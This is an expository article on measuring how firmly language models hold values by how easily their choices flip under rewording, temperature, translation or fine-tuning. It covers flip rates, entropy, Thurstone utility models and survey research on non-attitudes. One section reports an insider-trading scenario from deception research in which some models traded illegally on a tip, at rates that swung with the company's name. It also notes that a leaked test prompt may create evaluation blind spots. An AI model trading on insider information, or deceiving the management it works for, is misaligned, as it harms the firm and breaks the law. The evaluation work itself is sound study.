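# Measuring how firmly a language model holds its values by how easily its own choices change

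## What it means to test a model against its own earlier choices

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask these models questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life or whether a sure sum is better than a gamble, and the replies often lean one way. One way to judge how firmly a model holds such a leaning is to record its choices, change something small, such as the wording of the question, and check whether its new choices match the earlier ones.

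### How a model arrives at a choice

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. If a prompt ends with an instruction to answer A or B, the model might assign 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Someone who asks ten times will see A about eight times and B about twice, even though the model has not changed between runs.

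A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the 80–20 split sharpens to 94–6, and at T = 2 it flattens to 67–33. At zero, runs still differ slightly in practice, although the software always takes the most probable token and should produce the same output every time. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a trial in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The differences vanished only when the company changed the software so that the batching of requests no longer affected the arithmetic.

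Most replies are longer than a single letter, and many different sentences can express the same choice. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models. They defined the probability of an action as the total probability of all the token sequences that express a preference for it. The makers of many commercial models withhold token probabilities, so the team estimated each action's probability by sampling repeated replies, sorting them into actions by rule, and calculating the share of replies that chose each action.

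Grouping replies by meaning matters when testers compare two prompts. In a clinical example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt. Under a rewording with the same information, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the probability of an urgent verdict is 0.60 both times. A tester who compared phrases would wrongly conclude that the model's choice had changed.

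### What it means to say that a model has a value

A value here is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others, which observers infer from choices. The definition does not depend on whether a model has feelings. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a similar definition. They counted as a value any normative consideration that guides how a model settles on a response. They identified values from observable replies and found 3,307 distinct ones in 308,210 conversations.

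The philosophical tradition behind this modesty is interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein set out in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, whatever its internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to language agents, programs that add memory and planning routines to a language model. One such agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and without that desire, little would unify the many conversations it went on to have. The rival position, representationalism, also requires internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing behaviour.

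Both positions require some constancy. A desire can explain a pattern of conduct only if there is a pattern, and an internal state that guides behaviour under one phrasing but not the next is a poor candidate for a belief or a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability under small changes of prompt as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have a psychology at all. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) base their method on the assumption that a model must be consistent to have a value. Consistency can be a matter of degree, however, and firmness here means how much change or pressure it takes to alter the choices that a value governs.

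### Correct answers, human answers and the model's own answers

An examiner can mark a model's replies against a correct answer in arithmetic and on some moral questions. In 687 of the scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues used, one action is clearly preferable, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 have no clearly preferable action, so the examiner has no correct answer to mark against.

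A second option is to compare the model with people. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares models' clinical decisions with those of a panel of physicians, which measures how similar the models are to doctors. A model's decisions could be easy or hard to change regardless of how closely they match the panel's.

The standard that concerns us is the model's own earlier answers. The most frequent answer before any change is the reference answer, and later answers either match it or do not. How far this can come apart from correctness is plain from research on compression, the practice of storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. Engineers used to check a compressed model by its accuracy on standard tests. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, pointed out that accuracy can hold steady while individual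 answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar numbers, and they called these changes flips. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) has the starkest case. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 ended in exactly the same accuracy, and in half of those the two models still differed on more than 7% of questions. In the most extreme one, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers had gone from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. That is 34 questions each way. By the standard of correctness nothing had happened, while a third of the answers had changed. (So exact a balance arises by chance more easily on a short test, as the paper concedes.)

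Most questions about values have no answer key. In GYROval, both options in every scenario are legitimate, and a model's score is the share of its replies that fall on one side. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven of their twenty models the same items in Russian as well as English, and at a second temperature. Some changes of framing moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, though the models kept roughly the same order. So "this model is more traditional than that one" can remain true after a change that makes "this model is traditional" false.

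A model's consistency can also be compared with people's, by measuring how much each person's own answers vary. Moore and colleagues did this with 165 participants, asking some of them every paraphrase of a question and others several related questions on one topic. The large models were at least as consistent as the participants. This result doesn't show whether the models' values are good, since a model that recommended cruelty every time, however the question was worded, would also get a perfect score.

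### The general formula

Write x for the prompt and p(· | x) for the model's probabilities over the possible answers to it. A perturbation is a deliberate change, made to see whether the choice changes; it turns x into x′. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define sensitivity as

S(x) = E [ D( p(· | x), p(· | x′) ) ], with x′ drawn from Π.

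Here Π is a stated set of perturbations with a weight for each, D is a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, and E is the average. The formula measures how far the answer probabilities move, on average, when a perturbation is drawn at random from Π. Replacing the average with the largest movement would give the worst case instead of the typical one.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend the definition to changes in the system itself. The prompt then stays the same, and p′ gives the altered model's probabilities. They also explain that D should compare whole distributions because each reply is a single draw, and two draws can differ even when the perturbation did nothing. This is a problem for the common practice of comparing one reply to the original prompt with one reply to the altered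 prompt.

Nearly everything in the formula depends on Π, the set of wordings used to ask the question. There is no natural list of all the ways to ask a question, and Scherrer and colleagues say that the analyst has to choose a set and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. They used six equally weighted wordings, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. A tester who picks the set after seeing the answers can get almost any result, by adding wordings until one flips the answer or by dropping those that did, so the set needs to be declared beforehand.

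Choosing the set also means judging which changes *ought* to make no difference. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* describes a graded series of edits to the value-laden sentences in clinical cases, from light rewording to outright reversal of the values. The strength of the edit accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in how often decisions flipped. The paper presents this as robustness, which seems right for the light rewordings. It is much less clear for the reversals, because if a decision stays the same when the patient's stated wishes are reversed, those wishes may never have influenced it.

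### Five kinds of perturbation

Testers most often change the prompt while trying to keep its meaning the same. They swap in synonyms, reverse the order of the options, change the layout or translate the question. They can also give the model a persona, such as a nurse or a villain, or hold a long conversation that draws it away from its usual character. Another method is to change the temperature. When the answer is a single token, this changes how often the model gives each answer but not which answer is most probable.

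The remaining two kinds change the model's internals. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, which alters its weights, the numbers set during training. Disturbing the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, leaves the weights unchanged. Goldstein and Levinstein give a simple grammatical example. After the words "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". A researcher edits the internal representation of "these" from plural to singular and checks whether "apple" becomes more probable than "apples". Researchers have tried the same sort of edit on directions in the activations that correspond to cultural values.

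### Asking again and asking differently

Psychologists had already faced a similar problem with questionnaires, and they distinguish two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated sittings of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of a test that are supposed to measure the same thing. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies both to language models, calling them sampling stability (agreement when the same prompt is repeated) and perturbation stability (agreement across prompts that should be equivalent).

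In the experiment, the model chooses between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The team offered the model each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and worked out the amount at which it was indifferent between the two options, which is about 10 for a risk-neutral chooser. They then repeated this across what they call a perturbation reference class, a published list of changes that should not affect a genuine attitude to risk. The list includes 37 rewritings of the prompt and 31 added sentences.

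For three of the four leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, the indifference point varied between repeated runs by less than 0.04 tokens. For Claude Opus 5 it varied by 0.312 tokens, and it moved by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented in one conversation or in separate ones. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but a larger number on these measures means less stability. The list of added sentences is public, so readers can check it, and they may disagree with some of the choices. For example, one sentence states that a financial adviser will review the answer, and many people with real attitudes to risk would choose more carefully after hearing that.

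### The measures, on one example

Suppose that a model answers A in 80% of runs and B in the rest. After a rewording it answers A in 60%. The usual measures give these results:

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change of the most frequent answer | Compare the commonest answer before and after | No change: A both times |
| Flip rate | Share of later answers that differ from the reference answer | 40% |
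| Disagreement between single runs | Chance that one run before and one run after differ | 44% |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability | 0.2 |
| Entropy | Minus the sum of p × log₂ p over the answers | 0.72 bits before, 0.97 after |
| Spread | Highest rate of an answer across the versions, minus the lowest | 20 percentage points |

The total variation distance between the answer probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|) = 0.2. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answers in common. Many researchers instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

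The 44% is the sum of the two ways in which single runs can differ. The model answers A before and B after with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and B before and A after with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is therefore accurate to say that the model's answer did not change, since A remains the more common answer, and also that it changed nearly half the time. But two runs of the *original* prompt disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a raw flip rate needs a correction for chance. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) adds a caution about questions that have a correct answer. Although the flip rate is calculated without the answer key, a model that is nearly always right has little room to flip, so the rate partly tracks accuracy.

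Spread is simple to understand but easily inflated. If a third wording produced A in 90% of runs, the spread would rise to 30 points, and no additional wording could lower it. The spread also depends only on the two extremes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) notes that two models can have the same range even if one model's results are bunched at one end and the other's are evenly scattered.

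Entropy measures how undecided a model's answers are. With two options, it is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit when it splits evenly, so the rewording in the example has brought the model close to an even split. When answers to many wordings are pooled, the entropy is 1 bit if the model splits evenly between A and B under every wording, but also if it always answers A under half of the wordings and always answers B under the other half. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish these cases by computing the entropy separately for each wording and then averaging, which gives 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. They acknowledge that the second case is hard to interpret, since the model appears to hold definite beliefs that depend on how the question is worded.

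Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to keep ascribing beliefs and desires to such an unstable system. Each session with the model might be a separate agent with its own desires, or one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all the different outputs. Researchers who study values divide along similar lines, though some are more sceptical. The sceptics argue that if an answer flips under a trivial change, no value lay behind it, because a tendency has to persist to count as a value. Others hold that the model does have values and that the flips are noise around them, most common where the model only slightly prefers one option to the next. A third group holds that a model's values are specific to its context, so a different answer under another persona or in another task may express a different value, which the model holds just as firmly there.

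## The view that easily flipped answers show no values

Someone who values honesty in business has a reason not to trade on inside information, and that reason doesn't depend on the firm's name or the placement of a comma. If a trader broke the law for a firm called Phoenix but obeyed it for one called Meridian, we would ask why the names mattered rather than conclude that the trader was moderately honest.

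Sceptics apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that if a model's choice changes with the name of the firm, something other than honesty is deciding it. Averaging over many names doesn't help, because the average depends on which names the tester included. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, conclude that a model whose ethical stance changes with a comma or a company name "hasn't learned a moral rule", only a pattern of response. On this view, the model has no value to measure, not even a weakly held one.

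### An insider-trading test with the names changed

Henselmans and Prinzhorn of the Aithos Foundation published their experiment on 26 November 2025. They borrowed a scenario from earlier research on deception. The model acts as a trading agent for a firm close to bankruptcy, and a colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger, adding that management would be unhappy to discover anyone acting on it. The model then chooses whether to trade on the tip.

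The two researchers prepared 36 variations. Some changed the name of the agent, the manager, the company or the stock; others changed the sentence structure, punctuation or layout, or rewrote the whole scenario. They tested seven models 300 times on each version. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the highest and lowest rates of illegal trading were 88.7 percentage points apart. Changing only the company's name moved the rate from 43.0% (Meridian Partners) to 53.0% (Granite Capital), 77.3% (WhiteStone Inc) and 88.3% (Phoenix Asset Management). DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 had spreads of 70 points or more, and Qwen3-235B's rate also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused throughout.

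Chance can't explain gaps of this size. With 300 runs, the standard error of a rate is at most 2.9 points, so random variation would put the highest and lowest of 36 rates about 12 points apart. But not every rewrite clearly kept the original meaning. One changed the "reliable source" behind the tip to a contact, and changed a stock that "will skyrocket" to one that should jump significantly. A weaker tip is less tempting, so some of the 88.7-point gap may be a response to content. The effect of the company names is much harder to explain away, and it is the sceptics' best evidence.

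A follow-up from the same foundation complicates the conclusion. For *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, the Aithos team wrote 200 variants of the scenario at four different lengths and ran each one 100 times. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the original published wording, but in only 1% with shorter versions. The team now took the near-perfect refusals elsewhere as a sign of "genuine rule comprehension" and treated the published prompt as a peculiar trigger. They suspect that copies of it had entered the training data, though they leave the cause open. So one set of flips led Aithos first to deny that the model had learned a rule, and later to say that it had learned one with a hole in it. (A much shorter prompt also has less room for the pressures that make the original tempting, which may account for some of the refusals.)

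### Surveys of cultural values

Many researchers give models questionnaires that social scientists designed for people, then describe a model as individualist, say, or as closer to one country than another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind this practice:

- **Stability:** the result is a property of the model, so it survives changes to the test that preserve its meaning.
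- **Extrapolability:** agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement with it on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make the model take the perspective of a particular culture.

They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature zero, and ran each query three times.

The stability test used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. It reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. These format changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A closer human comparison would be how far people's answers move when the options are reversed, so the result doesn't show that models are less steady than people. It does show that when a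 tester places a model nearer to Japan than to Brazil, the placement may be due to the order of the options.

A second experiment looked at decisions instead of stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues then had the models rate the letters together or separately, on scales of four, five or six points, as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and with or without giving reasons first. Asking for reasons had an effect size of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. On power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, the effect was 0.015, and none of the other changes had an effect above 0.106. The instability was severe on some dimensions and slight on others, which a general claim that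 models have no cultural preferences doesn't predict.

The other two assumptions matter less to the sceptical argument. To test extrapolability, the team had the models answer a survey on behalf of 65 countries and then sorted the countries into groups. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. But survey data from real people had the same weakness, so the result counts against short questionnaires, whether models or people answer them. In the steerability test, models tried to answer as people from 15 countries would. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Optimising the prompt with software reduced this to 1.94 times. But a model that imitates people badly may still have values of its own, and firm values could even make its imitation worse.

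Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries ranked equally. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the forced choice, which seems right. But the neutral answers were perfectly consistent, and the equal worth of human lives is itself a value. Khan and colleagues don't reject such evaluations entirely either, saying that their work doesn't show them to be "fundamentally invalid".

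Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found similar results using the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, they put 62 of its questions to nine models, with ten kinds of change and 25 repetitions, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. They counted the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. When they reversed the options, the distribution stayed the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and none for the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. This is a strict test, because one different answer in 25 is enough to fail it, and the smaller models gave more varied answers even to an identical prompt.

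The direction of the changes is more informative. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often. Rupprecht and colleagues warn that a model's apparent attitudes may be artefacts of the prompt. A tester can cancel out a mild preference for the last option by asking the question with the options in both orders, but a twentyfold preference may leave little else in the answer to measure.

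### Personality questionnaires

The largest of these studies is PERSIST, with more than two million responses. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models two standard questionnaires with 71 statements in total. One covers broad traits such as agreeableness, and the other covers manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, which come close to values in the sense used here. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described them. The team put the statements in 250 random orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each, and varied the persona, whether the models reasoned in writing, and whether they saw earlier questions and answers. The team reports testing 25 open models, 23 of which took part in everything except the reasoning test.

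Their main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same statement across runs. Even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. That figure alone doesn't suggest a model without attitudes, although an average can hide a few statements on which the answers vary widely. Reordering the statements is also not a trivial change, because they came one at a time in a single conversation, and a new order changed which of its own answers the model could see.

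More surprisingly, reasoning in writing before answering made the models' answers more variable in most cases. The models gave different justifications in different runs and ended up at different ratings, even though they often assigned a higher probability to the rating they gave. Sceptics can fairly ask why reasoning would make answers vary more if the model already held an attitude. But the variation could also arise because a longer text involves more random draws, any of which can change the conclusion.

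Conversation history (the earlier questions and answers) also had mixed effects, greatly increasing variability in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights and reducing it in the four larger ones. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but this is hard to accept as it stands because larger models were steadier overall in their own results. They reply that the larger models' scores cluster near the ends of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

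All of these experiments used models that are now fairly old:

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large | May 2024 to early 2025 |
| Rupprecht and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, four other small models | 2024 |
| Henselmans and Prinzhorn | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-235B | December 2024 to August 2025 |
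| Tosato and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and 3, Gemma 2 and 3; for reasoning also DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 |

By December 2026 the newest of them was more than a year old, and many were over two.

### Unstable answers from human voters

Political scientists had this argument about people long before it arose about models. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed a survey that put the same policy questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, and chance alone would have produced 10. Gradual changes of mind could not explain this, because people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the 1958 answers would have been the better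 predictor.

Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answers at random. Let s be the share with fixed opinions. If the rest choose between two sides by chance, half of them will repeat their earlier answer, so the overall rate of agreement is

s + (1 − s)/2.

If this equals 13/20, or 0.65, then s = 0.3. On these assumptions, 30% of people have an opinion and 70% are guessing, and more than half of those who look consistent are guessers whose answers happened to match. Converse could test the model because anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a guesser, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. On a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electrical power, the data fitted the model almost perfectly. Other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed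 for a small third group who had really changed their minds. The guessers' answers became known as non-attitudes.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions. His model takes account of vagueness in their wording and in the answers on offer, and when he applied it to the earlier data, vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. In the simplest model of this kind, each answer is a fixed attitude plus an independent error. The correlation between any two interviews is then

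variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors).

If nobody's opinion had changed, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that 60% of the variation in answers was error. The correlation would also be the same over four years as over two, which is the pattern that led Converse to conclude that some respondents were guessing.

Converse and Achen drew different conclusions from the same unstable answers. Converse reasoned that people with a real opinion would repeat it, so those who don't repeat an answer probably have no opinion. Achen argued that a vague question will draw varied answers even from people with fixed opinions, so the variation can't show that opinions are missing. The sceptics apply Converse's argument to language models instead of voters, and anyone who blames the prompt for a model's changed answers is making Achen's argument.

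### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Random opinions and random measurement error produce the same data, a problem that Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) call observational equivalence in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. With people, researchers also can't tell a change of mind from random fluctuation using only two interviews, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) note in *A Theory of Survey Response*. This second problem is easier to handle with language models, because a model's weights don't change between runs and the tester can ask the same question 300 times.

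Comparing how different people answer the same questions helps separate the explanations. If the questions cause the instability, everyone's answers should be unstable. Converse found much more stable answers among people who had shown, unprompted, that they cared about an issue. He argued that reliability can't depend on the question alone if the question works for some people and not for others. Later researchers who compared people by general political knowledge often found little difference, which supported Achen's view. Freeder and colleagues instead compared people by whether they knew which candidate stood on which side of an issue. When they averaged answers to four economic questions to reduce measurement error, the correlation between 1972 and 1976 was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who got all four wrong.

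The insider-trading experiment has the same structure. Its 36 wordings moved Llama's answers across most of the scale but did not move those of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, so the wordings alone can't explain the shifts. This result supports the sceptics' claim about Llama but counts against extending it to all models, especially as the leading models of late 2026 often have spreads near zero.

Another approach is to improve the questions and see whether the flips go away. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) draws on 59 surveys, in most of which people answered an identical question twice within minutes. On average, 23.0% gave a different answer the second time. Better wording made no significant difference in any of four experiments. Jenke and King reject both of the old explanations and attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice. Their study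 also included 1,500 respondents simulated with Claude, which flipped far less often than people did, according to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026). A sceptic who takes any flip as proof that there is no value would have to deny that many people have values. The swing that followed Llama's company names is a better argument for the sceptic, because it was in addition to the variation between identical runs.

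Testers can also let respondents decline to take a side. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) describes an experiment that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when the question didn't mention that option and 22.4% when it did. The format had produced many of the apparent opinions. GPT-4o's switch to the neutral option looks similar, but "no preference" could mean either that it has no view or that it holds that the lives count equally. A better test would offer these as separate answers.

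The kind of inconsistency also matters. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) study the people whose ratings of replies help to train language models. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues take inconsistency on an identical item as a sign of a non-attitude, and inconsistency between equivalent wordings as a sign of a preference constructed on the spot. Llama showed both kinds. With one company name, it broke the law in 43% of runs, so its answers varied even when the prompt was identical. With another name, it broke the law in 88% of runs.

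Smith doubted that attitudes and non-attitudes are two separate classes. Many people have a weak or confused opinion, somewhere between a settled opinion and never having heard of the issue, and they fit neither of Converse's two groups.

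## The view that values are real and flips are noise around them

Someone with a weak opinion will sometimes give the opposite answer, but they still hold the opinion. Similarly, a kitchen scale whose reading wanders by a few grams will always show that a melon is heavier than an apple, but it may rank two similar apples differently each time, even though each apple has a definite weight.

Researchers who think that language models have real values explain flips as noise. They hold that a model ranks outcomes from better to worse, that this ranking is stable, and that each choice reflects it with a small error. If they are right, a model's choices should fit together into a single ranking, and its flips should occur mostly when it values two options almost equally. A model that merely reacted to surface details would not be expected to show either pattern.

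### The Thurstone model

The mathematics comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 to describe how people compare things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied it to language models. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. The utility varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing A over B is

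P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The top of the fraction is the gap between the mean utilities, and the bottom is the combined noise. Suppose that the combined noise is 1 and that a rewording pushes the model towards B by 0.2:

| Gap in favour of A | Chooses A before | Chooses A after the push | Majority answer |
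|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 46% | Reverses |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | Stays |
| 1 | 84% | 79% | Stays |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | Stays |

The push is the same size in every row, but it moves the nearly tied choice by eight percentage points, enough to reverse the majority, and the lopsided one by just over one point. Near-ties also flip without any push. If the true rate for A is 54%, a tester who asks ten times will find a majority for B 28% of the time and an even split 24% of the time, so the reference answer is often wrong.

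The sceptics' best evidence is that changing the company name raised Llama's rate of illegal trading from 43% to 88%. In Thurstone's model, that is a shift of about 1.4 times the noise, enough to cut a 98% majority to 74%, so defenders of the noise view can't dismiss it as a small disturbance that matters only near a tie. They can still say that each wording adds its own random error and that the errors cancel over many wordings, but then they have to accept that the errors are sometimes large.

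### Strong values in close conflict

The formula doesn't measure how strong the values on each side are. A model that doesn't care which of two fonts it uses will split its choices about evenly, and so will a model that cares a great deal about both honesty and kindness when it has to choose between a painful truth and a gentle lie.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* uses a formula that makes this easy to see. Its 50 clinical dilemmas, a set called VALUEPRISM, each offer two reasonable treatments that favour different values among autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. The formula for a decision-maker's choices is

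log-odds of option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J.

Each w is the weight the decision-maker gives to one of the four values. Each Δ, from −2 to 2, is how much better option 1 serves that value than option 2 does. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so zero means an even split.

When autonomy favours option 1 (Δ = 1) and the patient's good favours option 2 (Δ = −1), weights of 3 and 2.9 give log-odds of 0.1, so the decision-maker chooses option 1 in 52.5% of runs. Weights of 0.1 and 0 give the same rate. This case therefore can't distinguish someone who cares deeply about both values from someone who cares about almost nothing, and a small push will reverse the majority for either of them. A case where both values favour the same option would distinguish them, because the heavy weights would produce that choice 99.7% of the time and the light ones 52.5%.

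A high flip rate on one dilemma shows only that the gap is small compared with the noise, so the values involved may still be strong. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a low flip rate that the choice is firm. A model with very little noise will give the same answer almost every time even when the gap is tiny, and a push slightly larger than the gap will then change nearly every answer.

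Mazeika and colleagues give a concrete case. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first, so swapping the options reversed its choice every time. Judged by flips alone, no preference could be less stable. Yet in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. It had a definite view about cars and money, and $3,000 fell near the point where the two balanced. (The range from $1,000 to $10,000 is wide, however. If the order of the options decided the answer across most of it, GPT-4o's valuation of the car would be vague, which is different from being balanced at one price.)

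Mazeika and colleagues describe "always pick A" as a strategy that models have learned for expressing indifference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with B. Their evidence is that the Thurstone model predicts held-out choices better when they average the answers from both orders. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the model simply had a fixed bias towards one letter. With noise of 1 and a bias worth 2, a model would pick the favoured letter at least 97% of the time when the outcomes differ in value by 0.1, and the better outcome at least 98% of the time when they differ by 4. On either explanation, order effects are not evidence that a model lacks values if they disappear when one outcome is clearly better.

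### Ranking 500 outcomes

To test whether choices form a single ranking, Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, which had to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders, ten times per order, at temperature 1. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, software selected which ones to ask about. It fitted the Thurstone model to the answers so far, then looked for outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons.

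A model that answered at random would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in some cases. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three such choices are cycles of this kind, so the rate by chance is 25%. For the largest models it was below 1%. Their fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting better than those of small models did.

Some of this order is easy to achieve, since almost any source of answers would rank the kayak above the asteroid. Other tests are harder to pass by accident. The team compared the utility of each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results, and the two were closer in more capable models. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

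The robustness checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the punctuation and option labels, rephrased the request, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The roughly 500 utilities measured before and after each change were highly correlated. Changing the temperature left correlations above 0.99, while the number of repeated answers had a larger effect.

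A high correlation across a long list is poor evidence for any single narrow preference in it. Suppose that the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and that a rewording shifts each of them at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the original and reworded utilities will be 0.98, but if two outcomes start 0.1 apart, the rewording will reverse their order 36% of the time. The noise view predicts both the stable overall ranking and the frequent flips among neighbours. All the checks also kept the forced choice, without the neutral option that made GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappear when Khan and colleagues added it.

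*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models produce better work when an outcome they rank highly is at stake than when a low-ranked one is. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which was which, and found no general advantage for the high-ranked outcomes. The gaps in fitted utility averaged 2.18, which is too wide for near-ties to explain the result. The models may already have been working as well as they could. If they weren't, a preference that is very stable in a choice between A and B may have little influence on anything else.

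### Whether flips cluster near ties

Citing the fitted gaps as proof that flips happen near ties would be circular, because the Thurstone model gives a pair a small gap precisely when the answers to it are mixed. A proper test has to measure the gap in some other way.

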